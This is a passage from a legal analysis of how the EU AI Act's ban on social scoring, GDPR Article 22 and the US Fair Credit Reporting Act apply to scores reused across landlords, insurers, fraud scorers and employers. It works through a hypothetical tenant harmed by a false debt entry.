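Officials do find real problems through joined records. The tax authority examined the returns of about 78,200 private taxpayers in the FSV and corrected those of about 60,100, or 77%. In the benefits directorate's cases with a known outcome, about 83% of people had received money they were not entitled to. These figures are weaker evidence of fraud than they seem, because a correction can follow from an honest mistake, and PwC notes that a finding of wrongly received benefits does not establish intent. About 4,000 of the 5,800 people with such a finding had no report explaining it. The figures also don't show how many errors officials would have found in returns picked at random.

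Even taken at face value, these results support using a flag to decide whom to check, but not refusing someone debt relief because the flag exists. PwC found that the effects on private taxpayers were largest after a signal had left the directorate that entered it and reached people who knew less about it. Collection staff saw the code "1x1" but not the tip or query behind it, and the register rarely showed how an investigation had ended.

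The court's list in China has a stronger basis, because a judge has already ruled on the debt. But an airline's booking system checks only whether an identity number is on the list, so it treats a man who is hiding his savings the same as one who has since lost them or was listed by mistake. Chinese rules now at least set an end date for many records, whereas the FSV had none that staff observed. An end date limits how long a wrong flag does harm, but until then every receiver acts on the flag as if it were right.

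## Does the EU ban on social scoring catch scores spread over several systems?

China's plans for social credit prompted EU lawmakers to ban *social scoring* in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, named China as the example to avoid in 2023. As Genicot recounts, the European Commission first proposed a ban for public authorities only, but the final text, Article 5(1)(c), covers companies too. The ban therefore applies to banks, landlords, insurers and platforms that each run their own scores, although it was written with one state and one score in mind.

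The article bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to one of two kinds of bad treatment. The first is treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from (the unrelated-context test). The second is treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did (the proportionality test). Either kind is enough, but all the other conditions must hold. The ban applies to both the *provider*, who supplies an AI system, and the *deployer*, who uses it.

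The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition of the ban with examples. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. Genicot's reading overlaps with the Commission's because he sent a draft of his article to its drafting team in August 2024, and the guidelines reproduce some of the article's statements, so where the two agree, they are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

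### Which scores count

The ban covers only AI systems, so it misses the many scores that do not use AI. A landlord who refuses everyone with a credit score below 620 needs no AI to apply that rule, though a model may have produced the score. The Dutch tax authority's fraud register, the FSV, computed no score. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, cites the register to illustrate the dangers of judging people on data from many sources. But the register would probably fall outside the ban, as would the Chinese court's list of people who defy judgments. The ban could cover an AI risk model that used the register's entries.

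The score can be a number, a ranking or a label such as "high risk". The evaluation must run "over a certain period of time", which excludes a single rating based on one narrow setting. The Commission warns authorities not to let companies use this condition to get around the ban, and gives the example of a refugee camp where data from cameras and motion sensors are used to judge who might abscond. A credit file covering several years easily meets the condition. A fraud score for one payment is a less clear case, but it probably meets the condition too, because it draws on activity linked to the same email address and device on other sites, sometimes over years.

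Almost any behaviour or characteristic can count. The Commission's examples include paying debts, volunteering, obeying traffic rules, income, address, level of debt and type of car. Genicot concludes that nearly any AI-based score of an individual is a "social score" under this definition, and that a credit score fits it exactly. Whether a score is banned depends entirely on what happens to the person afterwards, not on how a company builds it.

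In paragraph 157 of the guidelines, the Commission writes that one body may collect data on social behaviour centrally, but that more often the data are stored in different places and someone combines them. A company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that it keeps no central file on anyone. But the paragraph is about scattered data that end up in one score. The guidelines do not discuss separate scores that are never combined.

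### When a score leads to bad treatment

The treatment must be a consequence of the score, but the Commission reads this requirement broadly. A system need only be capable of producing the bad outcome, so an authority can act against a provider before anyone suffers harm. The score need not be the only cause, and a person may take part in the decision, as long as the AI's output plays a "sufficiently important role". The body that makes the score may also be different from the body that uses it, as when a public authority buys a creditworthiness score from a specialist company. Here the Commission follows the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit agency's score as a decision in itself because lenders relied on it so heavily.

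The Commission does not explain how to measure whether a score plays a sufficiently important role, and the answer matters most for scores that feed into other scores. Suppose a credit score can earn an applicant up to 30 of the 100 points in a tenant score. Irene Walsh's credit score drops from 690 to 610, which cuts the points it earns her from 22 to 14. Her other records earn 30, so her total is 44 instead of 52, and her landlord requires 50. The credit score is a minor part of the formula, but she would have got the flat if it had not dropped. Genicot thinks that the ban is less likely to apply when a score is one element among many, which favours measuring by share of the formula. A court that cared about the applicant's position would ask whether the score changed the result.

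The ban covers both "detrimental" and "unfavourable" treatment. Detrimental treatment requires some harm, but unfavourable treatment only means that the person fares worse than others, for example because an agency singles her out for inspection. Rewarding some people can also count, since it treats the rest less favourably.

### Related to what?

The Act's unrelated-context test compares where the data came from with where the person is treated unfavourably. In paragraph 166, the Commission adds that the test is met only if the data have no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation, or if somebody uses them in a way that amounts to general surveillance. An evaluator may therefore use relevant data from another area of life.

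The Commission's examples show that the test concerns whether data are relevant to the decision. A tax authority may not choose whom to inspect by looking at taxpayers' social habits or internet connections. A welfare agency may not estimate fraud from the nationality of someone's spouse or from behaviour on social platforms, though it may use lawfully collected data that bear on the benefit. But even though a refugee camp and a workplace are very different settings, authorities may use records of how people behaved in a camp to decide about resettlement or jobs, because the Commission considers those records relevant.

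To show that data is relevant, a company seems to need a reason that an outsider could understand, not just a correlation. The Commission treats having an internet connection as unrelated to benefit fraud, even though the two might well correlate in some dataset. Companies could reply that their machine learning model kept a variable only because it predicts the outcome, but if prediction alone made data relevant, no data in a working model could be unrelated and the test would exclude nothing. Genicot also questions whether correlation is enough in newer credit scores that use the time of day when someone applied for a loan.

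Paragraph 170 has the most useful example of scoring across several areas of life. An insurer obtains spending and other financial data from a bank, and an AI system uses them to recommend refusing life insurance or charging more for it. The insurer is using banking records to make a decision about insurance, as American car insurers do with credit files. The Commission gives this as a case of banned scoring, even though the insurer doesn't combine separate scores or judge the customer's morals.

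The proportionality test weighs how badly the treatment affects someone against how serious their behaviour was. In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores, partly because they returned library books late or put rubbish out on the wrong day. Genicot finds the wording odd for statistical scores. A lender who counts an applicant's phone contacts is making a prediction rather than punishing the applicant, and would say that the seriousness of the behaviour is irrelevant. Even so, he argues, the test lets an authority challenge a score that serves one narrow purpose, and it may be the only way to do so when all the data are relevant.

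### The exemptions

According to a recital, one of the Act's explanatory passages, the ban should not affect lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose. The Commission concludes in paragraphs 175 to 177 that credit scoring, insurance underwriting, fraud detection and the scoring of users on online platforms are not banned as such. Each example comes with conditions, which matter for the cases in earlier sections.

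For credit scoring, the data must be financial and relevant, and the lender must comply with consumer law on the types of data it may use. For telematics (devices that record how someone drives), the Commission's example is an insurer that offers a tariff based on driving and raises the premium in proportion to the risk. General Motors' drivers mostly did not choose such a tariff, so a European insurer that bought similar reports from a broker would have to argue that the example applies to it.

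Fraud detection is exempt if the company uses relevant data and if the bad treatment is a justified consequence of "the fraudulent behaviour". Read literally, the exemption protects a company only when the customer committed fraud, and Walsh did not. That would leave every fraud system exposed to the ban, because all of them produce false positives. A milder reading would require treatment that is reasonable given the strength of the suspicion. Blocking one order for a desk lamp would then be allowed, but suspending an account indefinitely because of one disputed delivery might not be.

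Platforms may profile users for safety on their own services if they use relevant data and the treatment is proportionate to the misbehaviour. A shop may also handle returns faster for customers who rarely send things back, since everyone else keeps the standard process. A shop that barred a customer from all returns for a year, as Best Buy did in the United States, could not rely on that justification.

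Under paragraph 174, the ban does not cover ratings that users give one another, because adding up human opinions need not involve AI. It can cover them once an AI system analyses them together with other information. Foodinho's "excellence score" for couriers, which was partly based on customers' ratings, could therefore qualify as a social score if AI produced it. It would not be banned under the unrelated-context test, since both the ratings and their consequences concerned deliveries, so it could be banned only under the proportionality test.

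Each exemption covers scoring for one purpose. A bank, a fraud scorer, a car insurer and a platform can each meet the conditions for their own scoring, and the Commission does not ask any of them to consider that the others are scoring the same person.

### Walsh's case under the ban

Suppose that Walsh lives in an EU country and that all the scoring companies in her case use AI. The screening companies' tenant scores, which are merged scores, meet most of the ban's conditions because each evaluates her over time and leads to a refusal. The ban is harder to apply when the data are relevant to renting. Income plainly bears on whether she can pay rent, and a screening company would say the same of unpaid debts and eviction cases. It would have a much weaker case if it added her social media posts or payments for marriage counselling. The ban can therefore catch a merged score, and is more likely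 to do so the less the data have to do with the score's use. It most easily catches a general trustworthiness score that a provider offers to any customer, because such a score has no specific purpose to which the data could be relevant.

The burden of proof also helps her. When an authority checks a system, paragraph 171 puts the burden on the provider and deployer to show what types of data they use, where the data came from, that the data belong to the context in which they use the score, and that the treatment is justified. A screening company has that information and Walsh does not. But the Commission's list does not include whether the entries are true, so the company could show that it lawfully bought a credit file with an "unpaid" debt in it without ever having to show that she owed the money.

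The ban does not apply equally to all the reused scores in her case. Genicot argues that a European landlord, employer or car insurer who reuses a credit score could breach the ban even if the score's maker never intended it. His argument would apply directly to a landlord who set a minimum credit score. The landlord would then be the offender, and the credit bureau could keep selling the same score to banks. Genicot quotes a Canadian legal scholar who compares a bad credit entry to a default judgment that rests only on the creditor's version of events. The landlords in her case likewise saw only the creditor's account of the missing desk.

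The Commission's relevance test weakens this argument against landlords, because a history of unpaid debts appears related to paying rent, even if it is a poor predictor for voucher holders such as Mary Louis. The argument would be stronger against employers, since the American study of bankruptcy flags found them nearly useless for predicting who keeps a job.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers Walsh's car insurer. The life insurance example suggests that raising her premium because of her credit file is banned, but the Commission also calls risk scoring essential to insurance and does not condemn it. These positions are consistent only if the insurer can explain why these particular data matter. American regulators' doubts about credit-based insurance scores apply even more strongly to a debt for a desk.

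The most disproportionate act in the case was the short-stay platform's suspension of her account, without giving a reason, over one disputed delivery at a furniture shop. The ban probably does not cover this suspension, because the platform relied on a stored accusation. A person at the shop decided that she was lying, the fraud scorer stored that conclusion, and the platform applied a fixed rule to it, so AI may have played no part. The ban could apply if the platform had suspended her because a model gave her a high fraud score.

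The three landlords refused her independently, each relying on a separate score. The ban applies only if "the social score" leads to the bad treatment, and no single score left her without a flat. An authority that examined the three screening companies separately could find each time that the data was relevant and the refusal proportionate.

The Commission's worst case, in paragraph 168, is a single government system that rates citizens on their social life, online activity, shopping and punctuality with bills. People with low scores pay more for loans and have trouble travelling, renting and finding work. Walsh's outcomes are similar. She pays more for insurance, cannot rent and cannot book a room, but these outcomes do not all come from one system.

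### Could a wider reading reach parallel refusals?

The contrary reading rests on the proportionality test. The Commission writes that an authority should weigh the severity of the impact and all the relevant circumstances. A refusal does more harm when every other landlord has also refused, so an authority might find the third refusal disproportionate even if the first was not. This reading needs no new legal text and fits the Commission's stated aim of preventing people's exclusion from society.

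But it would mean that the third landlord was breaking the law and the first was not, although both did the same thing to the same person with the same information. Neither knows about the other, so a landlord could comply only by asking each applicant who else had turned her down, and her answer would create one more record to hold against her. Courts tend to be reluctant to penalise a company for facts it could not have known.

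The objection is much weaker against a company that supplies many decision-makers. Pymetrics, the hiring vendor, could have seen which applicants failed everywhere. A screening company that serves most landlords in a city is in the same position, and an authority could reasonably expect it to consider the combined effect of its own scores. But such a case involves one provider whose scores affect many decisions, so the ban's requirement that a score cause the treatment is much easier to meet.

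An authority could also stretch the ban by tracing the refusals to a common source. If all three of Walsh's screening companies relied mainly on the credit bureau's AI-made score, the authority could treat that score as the cause of all three refusals, because the ban can apply even when one body makes the score and another uses it. In her case, the common source is more likely to be the collector's false "unpaid" entry, which did not come from an AI system evaluating anyone.

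Genicot's view that the ban is flexible is therefore persuasive for reuse. Article 5(1)(c) refers to social scores rather than social scoring systems, so an ordinary score can become a banned one through its use. The ban also has no exceptions, unlike the EU's older rule against fully automated decisions. However, a court could read the recital on lawful evaluation so broadly that the ban covers only what data protection or consumer law already forbids. The Commission rejects that reading in principle, saying that the Act gives additional protection, but its guidelines mention compliance with other laws so often that a company could understandably read them that way. Genicot leaves open whether courts will accept his interpretation. Even if they do, it makes only the idea of a *context* flexible, and the ban still requires a *score*.

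In the Fraunhofer researchers' welfare scenario, one agency's AI passes a "high risk" label to the other agencies, and unfavourable treatment follows. The ban could well apply wherever an agency has no good reason to consider that label. If the agencies' agents instead reach the same conclusion separately, from similar data, there is no shared label for the ban to apply to.

At the other extreme is a letting agent who asks a general-purpose AI model whether Walsh would be a reliable tenant. The agent uses an AI system, the answer may label Walsh, and it may rest on anything the model finds about her online. On paper this is one of the clearer candidates for the ban, and the agent could never meet the burden of showing where the data came from. But no authority would learn of the question unless the agent kept the conversation and somebody complained.

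### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions on supervision and enforcement since 2 August 2025. According to FPF, no authority had announced any action over social scoring by March 2026. The Commission later said it would begin enforcing more of the Act's provisions, including the bans, on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, share responsibility for enforcement.

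The AI Office received 38 more staff for this, as McNeil reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and the Commission opened confidential channels for tech workers and users to report violations. The new staff must also monitor the makers of the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A channel for users helps only those who know that an AI system judged them, and Walsh's letting agent told her just that she "did not meet the criteria".

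National authorities have begun to look at banned AI practices. In September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced that the first inspections were complete and that they covered telemarketing, among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketers rarely decide who gets a home or a loan, so these inspections are unlikely to clarify how the ban applies to scores like Walsh's.

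Before the ban on social scoring took effect, the Dutch data protection authority asked the public for comments on its criteria, as the legal research service DataGuidance reported. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, urged the authority to keep the ban clear and free of loopholes. The authority published the responses in 2025, and the trade outlet PPC Land summarised them. Respondents pointed to research in which explaining a scoring system made people trust the process more but did not guarantee fairer outcomes, since people relied too heavily on the scores. They also warned that people with low scores find it harder to recover, and asked for independent audits and a way to challenge results. These are comments from interested parties, not findings about particular companies, but the concern about recovery applies to someone whose low score in one place leads to a low score in the next.

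In October 2026 the authority published findings from a sample of debt collectors, the kind of company that passed on Walsh's $480 debt. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports that collectors use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for a debtor's contact details, bank details, business records and social media activity. The authority warned of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, and said that an employee who can answer for the outcome must take part in important decisions.

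Finding a debtor's new address is not scoring, but a collector whose AI changed her score because of her holiday photographs would come close to the Commission's examples of unrelated data. The collector could answer that the photographs show she has money, and landlords and insurers would make the same argument about relevance. A ruling on a case like this would be more useful than further guidance, but the Dutch authority will have less money to pursue one. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) puts its 2027 budget at €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026.

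### The delay to the high-risk rules

Most scoring that the ban does not cover was meant to fall under a second set of rules. The Act permits AI systems it classes as *high-risk*, but their providers must manage the risks, control the quality of the data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk uses. Genicot adds that a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, so a company that scores individuals cannot avoid these rules by claiming that its system does only a minor task.

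These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for certain systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also added a ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images. None of the nine bans mentions the combined effect of separate systems.

The postponed duties would have helped to enforce the ban on social scoring. The Commission expects companies that meet them to be less likely to engage in banned scoring, and the documentation would give an authority a place to start investigating. The duties also require a provider to state its system's intended purpose and reduce the risks of misuse that it can reasonably foresee. Genicot suggests that choosing employees by credit score could count as such misuse. The provider would then have to address it, for example in its instructions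 to customers, although the Act does not forbid the misuse itself. A credit bureau has no such duty under the Act until December 2027.

Some deployers must also test a high-risk system's effects before using it. According to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026), this test becomes mandatory in December 2027, and the Dutch authority has urged these deployers to prepare for it now.

Even then the duties will cover only part of Walsh's case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses is specific:

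| System in Walsh's case | High-risk from December 2027? |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau's credit score | Yes, if it uses AI |
| Screening companies' tenant scores | Only if they count as judging creditworthiness |
| Car insurer's credit-based score | No, the list covers life and health insurance |
| Fraud scorer's event scores | No, the list excepts the detection of financial fraud |
| Short-stay platform's account suspensions | No |

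A tenant score that includes a credit file looks much like a judgment of creditworthiness, but a screening company could reply that it predicts conduct in a tenancy, which the list of high-risk uses does not mention. The exception for fraud detection matters more, because it exempts the fraud scorer that spread the shop's accusation from all the high-risk duties, even after they take effect.

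## Do rules on automated decisions and consumer reports catch what the ban misses?

The AI Act's ban on social scoring probably doesn't cover the platform that suspended Irene Walsh, because AI may have played no part. Two older laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates reports about people that others use to decide on credit, insurance, jobs and homes.

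### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruiting without any human involvement. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human review, give their side and contest the decision.

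For years the word "solely" made it easy for banks and credit bureaus to avoid the rules on automated decisions. A bank could argue that its employee had made the decision, even if he always followed the credit score. The credit bureau could argue that it had only supplied a number. A customer who asked for the reasons got no explanation from either, since the bank did not know how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau had not refused her.

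In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the data it had used and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

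The Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice pointed out that only the score's maker has the information a refused customer needs, so she would be left without protection if the rule did not cover the maker.

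Under the ruling, a company that produces scores now needs one of the three exceptions itself. It usually has no contract with the person it scores, so it must rely on that person's consent or on a national law. The Court doubted that Germany's law on scoring qualified and left the question to the court in Wiesbaden.

The Court did not say how often a client must follow a score before the client "draws strongly" on it. A letting agent who follows the recommendation 97 times in 100 surely does, but one who overrules it in a third of cases may not, and then neither the score nor the refusal falls under Article 22. SCHUFA responded publicly that its clients consider the score important but usually not decisive. Only the clients' records could show whether that is true, and a refused applicant cannot see them.

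Judges have also checked whether employees at the company that makes the final decision have a real say in it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software signalled fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, and the drivers had to sue to find out how little those employees had done. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, treated the closures as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

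### What a refused customer can ask to know

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what that means in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. This is a clear example of a reused score, because a judgment about repaying debts decided whether she could have a phone contract.

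The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs her interest against the company's. National law cannot rule out access in advance.

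Suppose Walsh lives in the EU and one landlord's screening company, whose formula gives up to 30 of its 100 points for the credit score, has to explain her 44. Three honest answers are possible:

- Your score would have been 52, and the landlord's minimum was 50, if your credit score had been 690.
- Your score would have been 52 if your credit file had not contained an unpaid debt of $480.
- Credit history counts for up to 30 points in our model.

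With the first answer, she has to go back to the credit bureau and ask again. The second leads her directly to the furniture shop's mistake. The third contains no information about her and would probably not meet the ruling's requirements. The Court did not say how far back an explanation must go, so a company with several true answers may choose the least useful one that meets those requirements.

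### A reputation rating that people chose

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet estimate whether people will pay. Mevaluate, an Italian venture made up of an association and a company, wanted to rate people's general reputation. Members would upload certificates and other documents to a web platform, and an algorithm would turn them into a rating covering their criminal, tax and civil record, work and civic engagement, and education. Others could consult the rating before doing business with them. The rating was designed to merge these areas, and its promoters argued that it would replace gossip and forged references with verified documents.

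The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, banned the project in November 2016, before the GDPR applied. It doubted that an algorithm could reliably measure something as complex as reputation and feared for people's dignity, since a rating could affect their working and private lives. It also doubted that consent would be freely given. Someone whose landlord or client expects a rating can hardly refuse one, and not having one would soon look suspicious.

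A Rome court largely lifted the ban in 2018, reasoning that people may agree to be rated. In May 2021 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, set that judgment aside. It held that people cannot validly consent to an algorithm without knowing how it works and which elements it takes into account. When the dispute returned in 2023, the same court sided with Mevaluate, holding that users need not understand the mathematics as long as the company describes the procedure to them in enough detail.

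The case turned from whether anyone should rate reputations to how well the company had described its rating. That test suits a small club that people join by choice, but it doesn't address the Garante's worry about people who have to join. A well-documented reputation score could pass the 2023 test no matter how many landlords demanded it. The AI Act's ban might now stop such a rating where consent rules don't.

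### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its digital omnibus package. The changes would replace the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission presented this as a clarification, and it would solve a real problem for lenders that offer loans online within seconds. In practice, though, banks and landlords could automate refusals without showing that they had to.

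EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, asked the Commission in a joint opinion to clarify the change. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice had interpreted it.

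Member state governments, negotiating in the Council, appear to have dropped the redesign of Article 22. The Council's presidency circulated a draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the redesign among the changes that seem to have gone. By June the file was moving to the European Parliament. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favours more of the Commission's reforms, predicted that the Council would deliver less than the Commission had proposed. Parliament could still bring the redesign back. Until both institutions agree on a text, Article 22 and the two judgments apply as before.

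The Commission's wording would have helped landlords more than the screening companies that score applicants, because it widens the contract exception and those companies have no contract with them.

### Consumer reports in the United States

In American law, the FCRA covers reports about people based on how others use them. It defines a *consumer report* as any communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, and that others use or expect to use as a factor in deciding whether she qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the law lists. A *consumer reporting agency* is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply these reports to others. The report need only be a factor "in whole or in part", so it is still covered when a person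 signs the refusal.

The breadth was deliberate. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) quotes the debates of the time. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the law, described a company with files on 45 million people that recorded drinking, marital trouble and adultery, based largely on talking to neighbours. Congress was already worried that one record could harm a person in several areas of life. A passage in the 1970 Congressional Record warned that computerised files could leave a person "unemployable or uninsurable" and also keep him from getting a mortgage.

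The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) controls who may see a consumer report and requires that people be told when one has counted against them. An agency may supply a report only for a permitted purpose, such as a decision about a loan, a job, an insurance policy or a transaction the consumer started, including a rental application. These limits reduce snooping, but they let lenders, landlords, insurers and employers all use the same file. The FCRA therefore permits most reuse of credit records and tries to make it visible.

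A business that refuses someone, or charges her more, because of a consumer report must tell her so and name the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy of her file within 60 days and dispute anything in it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. Employers must also tell an applicant that they will obtain a report, get her written permission and give her a copy before they turn her down. A renter usually learns of the report only after the refusal, when the flat may already be gone.

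The notice requirement has gaps even where the law clearly applies. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an insurer owes a new customer a notice only if it charges her more than it would have without looking at her credit. Suppose the price without a credit check is $1,300. A customer who is charged $1,250 because her credit is middling gets no notice, even though she pays $350 more than customers with excellent credit pay for the same cover.

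Suing is even harder if a false mark has not yet done any damage. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the case about false terrorist alerts, the Supreme Court held that class members could sue over the alerts in federal court only if their reports had gone out to businesses, which excluded 6,332 people.

### Are hiring scores consumer reports?

Eightfold AI, a Californian company, sells hiring software to more than 100 large employers. Its *match score* rates an applicant's likelihood of success in a job from 0 to 5. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in January 2026 on behalf of everyone in their position. They claim that the score is a consumer report and that Eightfold has ignored the FCRA and a similar Californian law; they do not claim that the score is biased. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), they allege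 that nobody told them Eightfold would create a report, asked their permission, or let them see and dispute it before an employer rejected them.

The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet and device activity that applicants never submitted. It also alleges that recruiters usually read only the highly ranked applications and that low-ranked ones are often discarded unread. Eightfold responds that its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold called itself a maker of software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from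 outside sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

Whether the company is right about its data is a question of fact, but it is harder to decide what legally counts as "assembling or evaluating" information about somebody. A background-check firm that searches court records for an employer is a reporting agency, while a company that sells spreadsheets does not become one when an employer uses a spreadsheet to rank applicants. Eightfold falls between the two because it says it has trained its model on the profiles of more than a billion people, even if it scores each applicant using only her CV and the job description.

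In 2024 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, issued guidance that would have favoured the plaintiffs. It said a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm, or if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, including the company's other customers. Pymetrics fits the second test well because it reused an applicant's game results from one client when they applied to another. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Epstein Becker Green notes that the statute is unchanged and the court has to interpret it for itself.

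The case moved to the federal court for northern California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open on 1 October. The FCRA allows $100 to $1,000 in damages per person for wilful violations, so a class of a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

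If Eightfold wins on its main argument, other scorers could copy its arrangement. A tenant screening company might install its model on a landlord's computer, let the landlord upload the applicant's papers, and say that it sells software, not reports. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would get notices, copies of their reports and a way to dispute them, but a rejected applicant would still have to read each employer's notice to learn that the same company had scored her for all of them.

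### The rule on data brokers that never took effect

A data broker can stay outside the FCRA with a clause that bars customers from using its data to judge whether people qualify for anything. If a landlord ignores the clause and rejects an applicant based on the broker's file, the broker still does not treat that file as a consumer report. The applicant may get no notice, and the broker may offer her no way to dispute the data.

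In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule to close this route. A broker's data would have counted as a consumer report if any buyer used it for a purpose the FCRA covers, whatever the contract said. Data on a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would have counted as a consumer report regardless of how the buyer used it. Brokers use names, addresses and identity numbers from credit files to match records, and the rule would also have restricted the sale of that information.

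Industry groups objected that the proposed rule went beyond the statute and would hamper fraud prevention and identity checks, which rely on the same identifying data. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the proposal, saying such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time and did not fit its current reading of the FCRA.

In the best-documented case, brokers sold insurers reports on General Motors drivers. Those reports were made for insurance decisions, so they fit the existing definition of a consumer report without a new rule. The withdrawal matters more where a broker can claim not to know why its customers are buying.

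### What Walsh can see

If Walsh lives in the United States, the agent's letter saying she "did not meet the criteria" breaks the FCRA because it does not name the screening company. Her first useful documents would be proper notices from each landlord, which would give her the names of three companies and access to their files, each with the collector's $480 entry. Her insurer's letter does mention credit information, and it must name the agency that supplied it, but it does not have to say how much of the $310 increase comes from the debt.

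She can then dispute the entry. The credit bureau must pass her dispute to the collector, who will probably ask the shop, which still has the courier's record of a delivery. A careless investigator would stop there and confirm the debt. Her best evidence is the bank's letter reversing the payment, which the bureau must consider if she sends it. Even if she wins quickly, the correction will come too late for the first flat, because she applied in May and a 30-day investigation would run into June.

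The fraud scorer's mark against Walsh could be a consumer report, because it bears on her character and the platform uses it to decide whether to deal with her. The nearest precedents involve Certegy and TeleCheck, companies that advised shops on whether to accept a customer's cheque. The Federal Trade Commission treated both as consumer reporting agencies, and each agreed to pay $3.5 million, Certegy in 2013 and TeleCheck in 2014, over how it handled disputes and accuracy. A fraud scorer can argue that its work is different because it checks whether the person paying is the real owner of the card. That argument is good for stolen cards but poor in Walsh's case, because the shop accuses her of lying about her own purchase.

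In the EU, the GDPR requires any organisation to show her the data it holds about her on request, so she does not have to settle what kind of company the fraud scorer is. Since a 2023 judgment about Austria's postal service, the organisation must normally also name the actual recipients of her data. If she asks the furniture shop who received her data, it should name the fraud scorer and the collector. But she has to think of asking the shop, and a renter who has just lost three flats has little reason to suspect that a desk had anything to do with it.

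Article 22 reaches her links unevenly:

| Link in Walsh's case | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Three tenant scores | Probably, since the agents follow them |
| Credit score inside a tenant score | Unclear, because the screening company draws on it but makes no contract with her |
| Higher car premium | Probably, if nobody at the insurer reviewed it |
| Second shop's blocked order | Probably not, since one lost order is too minor |
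| Platform's suspension | Probably, since a rule closed her account when she needed a room |

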